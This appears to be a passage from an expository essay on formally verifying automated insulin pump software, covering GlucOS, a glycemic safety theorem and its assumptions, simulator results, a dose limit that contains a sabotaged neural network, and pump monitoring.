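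Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024), in *GlucOS*, translated the most critical parts of their pump software into Dafny and proved them correct. They found nine bugs, none in the core dosing algorithms. The bugs were in parts that had seemed less important, such as user settings, but that affected dosing in subtle ways. Dafny cannot produce code in Swift, the language the app uses, so the researchers copied the corrections back by hand, line by line, and tested the result. The proof therefore covers only the Dafny version, and the running app's match with it depends on careful copying and tests.

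**The rule.** Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, proved a safety theorem for a different controller. They used a standard model in which glucose changes at the rate

dG/dt = −S·G − X·(G + B) + D.

B is the patient's baseline glucose, and G is how far the current level is above it. S is how quickly the body returns glucose to baseline unaided, X is the strength of insulin's action, and D is the glucose arriving from meals. Two more equations describe how insulin from the pump enters the blood and takes effect. The family consists of all patients whose parameters lie within stated ranges, eating any meals that keep D between zero and a stated maximum.

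The theorem says that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL if the controller's settings meet certain conditions. At 180, the rule sets its target for insulin action to the maximum. One condition requires

(lowest possible X at that point) × 180 > highest possible D,

so glucose must be falling at 180 and cannot go higher. At 70, the target for extra insulin action is zero, and the body's own recovery has to outweigh any action that remains. With a baseline of 80 and the average S of 0.028 per minute, glucose recovers by 0.28 mg/dL per minute. The remaining X must therefore be below 0.28/70, or 0.004 per minute.

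The pump cannot measure insulin in the blood, so the software estimates it. The theorem assumes that these estimates are never off by more than a fixed amount, which Singh and colleagues set at three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 is larger than that. The proof is otherwise deterministic, but this limit makes it depend on a statistical assumption.

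In 300 simulated three-day runs with patients from the family, glucose stayed in range 100% of the time. Singh and colleagues then tried the controller on six virtual patients in a more detailed simulator, which tracks 13 quantities instead of three. With three meals a day, glucose was in range 93.4% of the time, well above the clinical target of 70%. It was above 180 for the rest, about 95 minutes a day, and never below 70. However, the guarantee no longer held, because these patients did not follow the theorem's equations.

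Real patients can also fall outside the family that the theorem covers. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* reports that insulin sensitivity varies over periods from hours to years, and lists alcohol, stress and exercise among the challenges of daily life. Exercise is a particular problem because the theorem assumes that D is never negative. During exercise, muscles take up glucose without needing insulin, which has the same effect as a negative D.

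Better simulators can rule out some bad controllers early. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts a simulator with 300 virtual patients in place of preclinical trials of automated insulin pumps, according to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*. The pumps still have to be tested on people. Seven people tried *GlucOS*, but only one used it for dosing, while the other six used only its low-glucose warnings.

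By the earlier formula, researchers would need about 30 million steps without a failure of the model, or nearly 300 years of use by one patient, to be 95% confident that ε is no more than 1 in 10 million. This assumes that failures are independent. But one unusual patient might be outside the family all the time, so a year of data from 300 people would be more informative than many years from a few.

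### When does the division help?

Dividing the problem helps most when a proof covers the new part of the design. Researchers can measure how patients using existing controllers respond to insulin. The results also apply to a new controller, provided it keeps glucose and insulin within the measured ranges. A verifier can check that condition relative to the model of patient response based on those measurements. The support constraint then restricts the state of the patient's body but not the controller's design.

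Venugopalan and colleagues used a similar constraint to let a neural network choose doses. A simple rule calculates a safe dose for comparison, and the network may run ahead of it by at most three hours' worth of the insulin a patient needs between meals. They tested this limit on 21 virtual patients:

| Who sets the dose | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Simple rule | 82.5% |
| Neural network, no limit | 88.4% |
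| Neural network, with the limit | 86.8% |
| Network sabotaged to give ten times the dose, no limit | 0% |
| Sabotaged network, with the limit | 78.2% |

The limit restricts how much insulin the patient receives but not how the network works. It reduced the network's improvement over the simple rule by about a quarter and prevented overdoses that would have been fatal.

The division helps little when the new part is the one that needs evidence. If a company invents a new kind of insulin, the old measurements no longer describe how patients respond. Proving the pump's dosing software correct cannot replace new measurements, and would hardly change the insulin's chance of failing in trials. Most new drugs and DNA sequences, and policies that change how people behave, also need new measurements that a proof cannot replace.

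Monitoring can reduce the remaining risk if problems show up before they cause serious harm. *GlucOS* compares each patient's glucose with its predictions and stops the insulin pump if glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected. If this continues for two hours, it hands dosing over to the patient.

But stopping the pump does not remove the insulin already in the body, which can act for up to eight hours. Suppose a patient's glucose should stay at 130 but drops to 90 in an hour, and the pump then stops. If the fall halves every hour, glucose drops by another 20, then 10, then 5, and approaches 50, well below the safe limit of 70. *GlucOS* therefore also warns patients when the recent trend points to low glucose within 15 minutes, so they can eat sugar in time. A laboratory that releases a harmful virus has no comparable remedy, even if a monitor detects the mistake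 at once.
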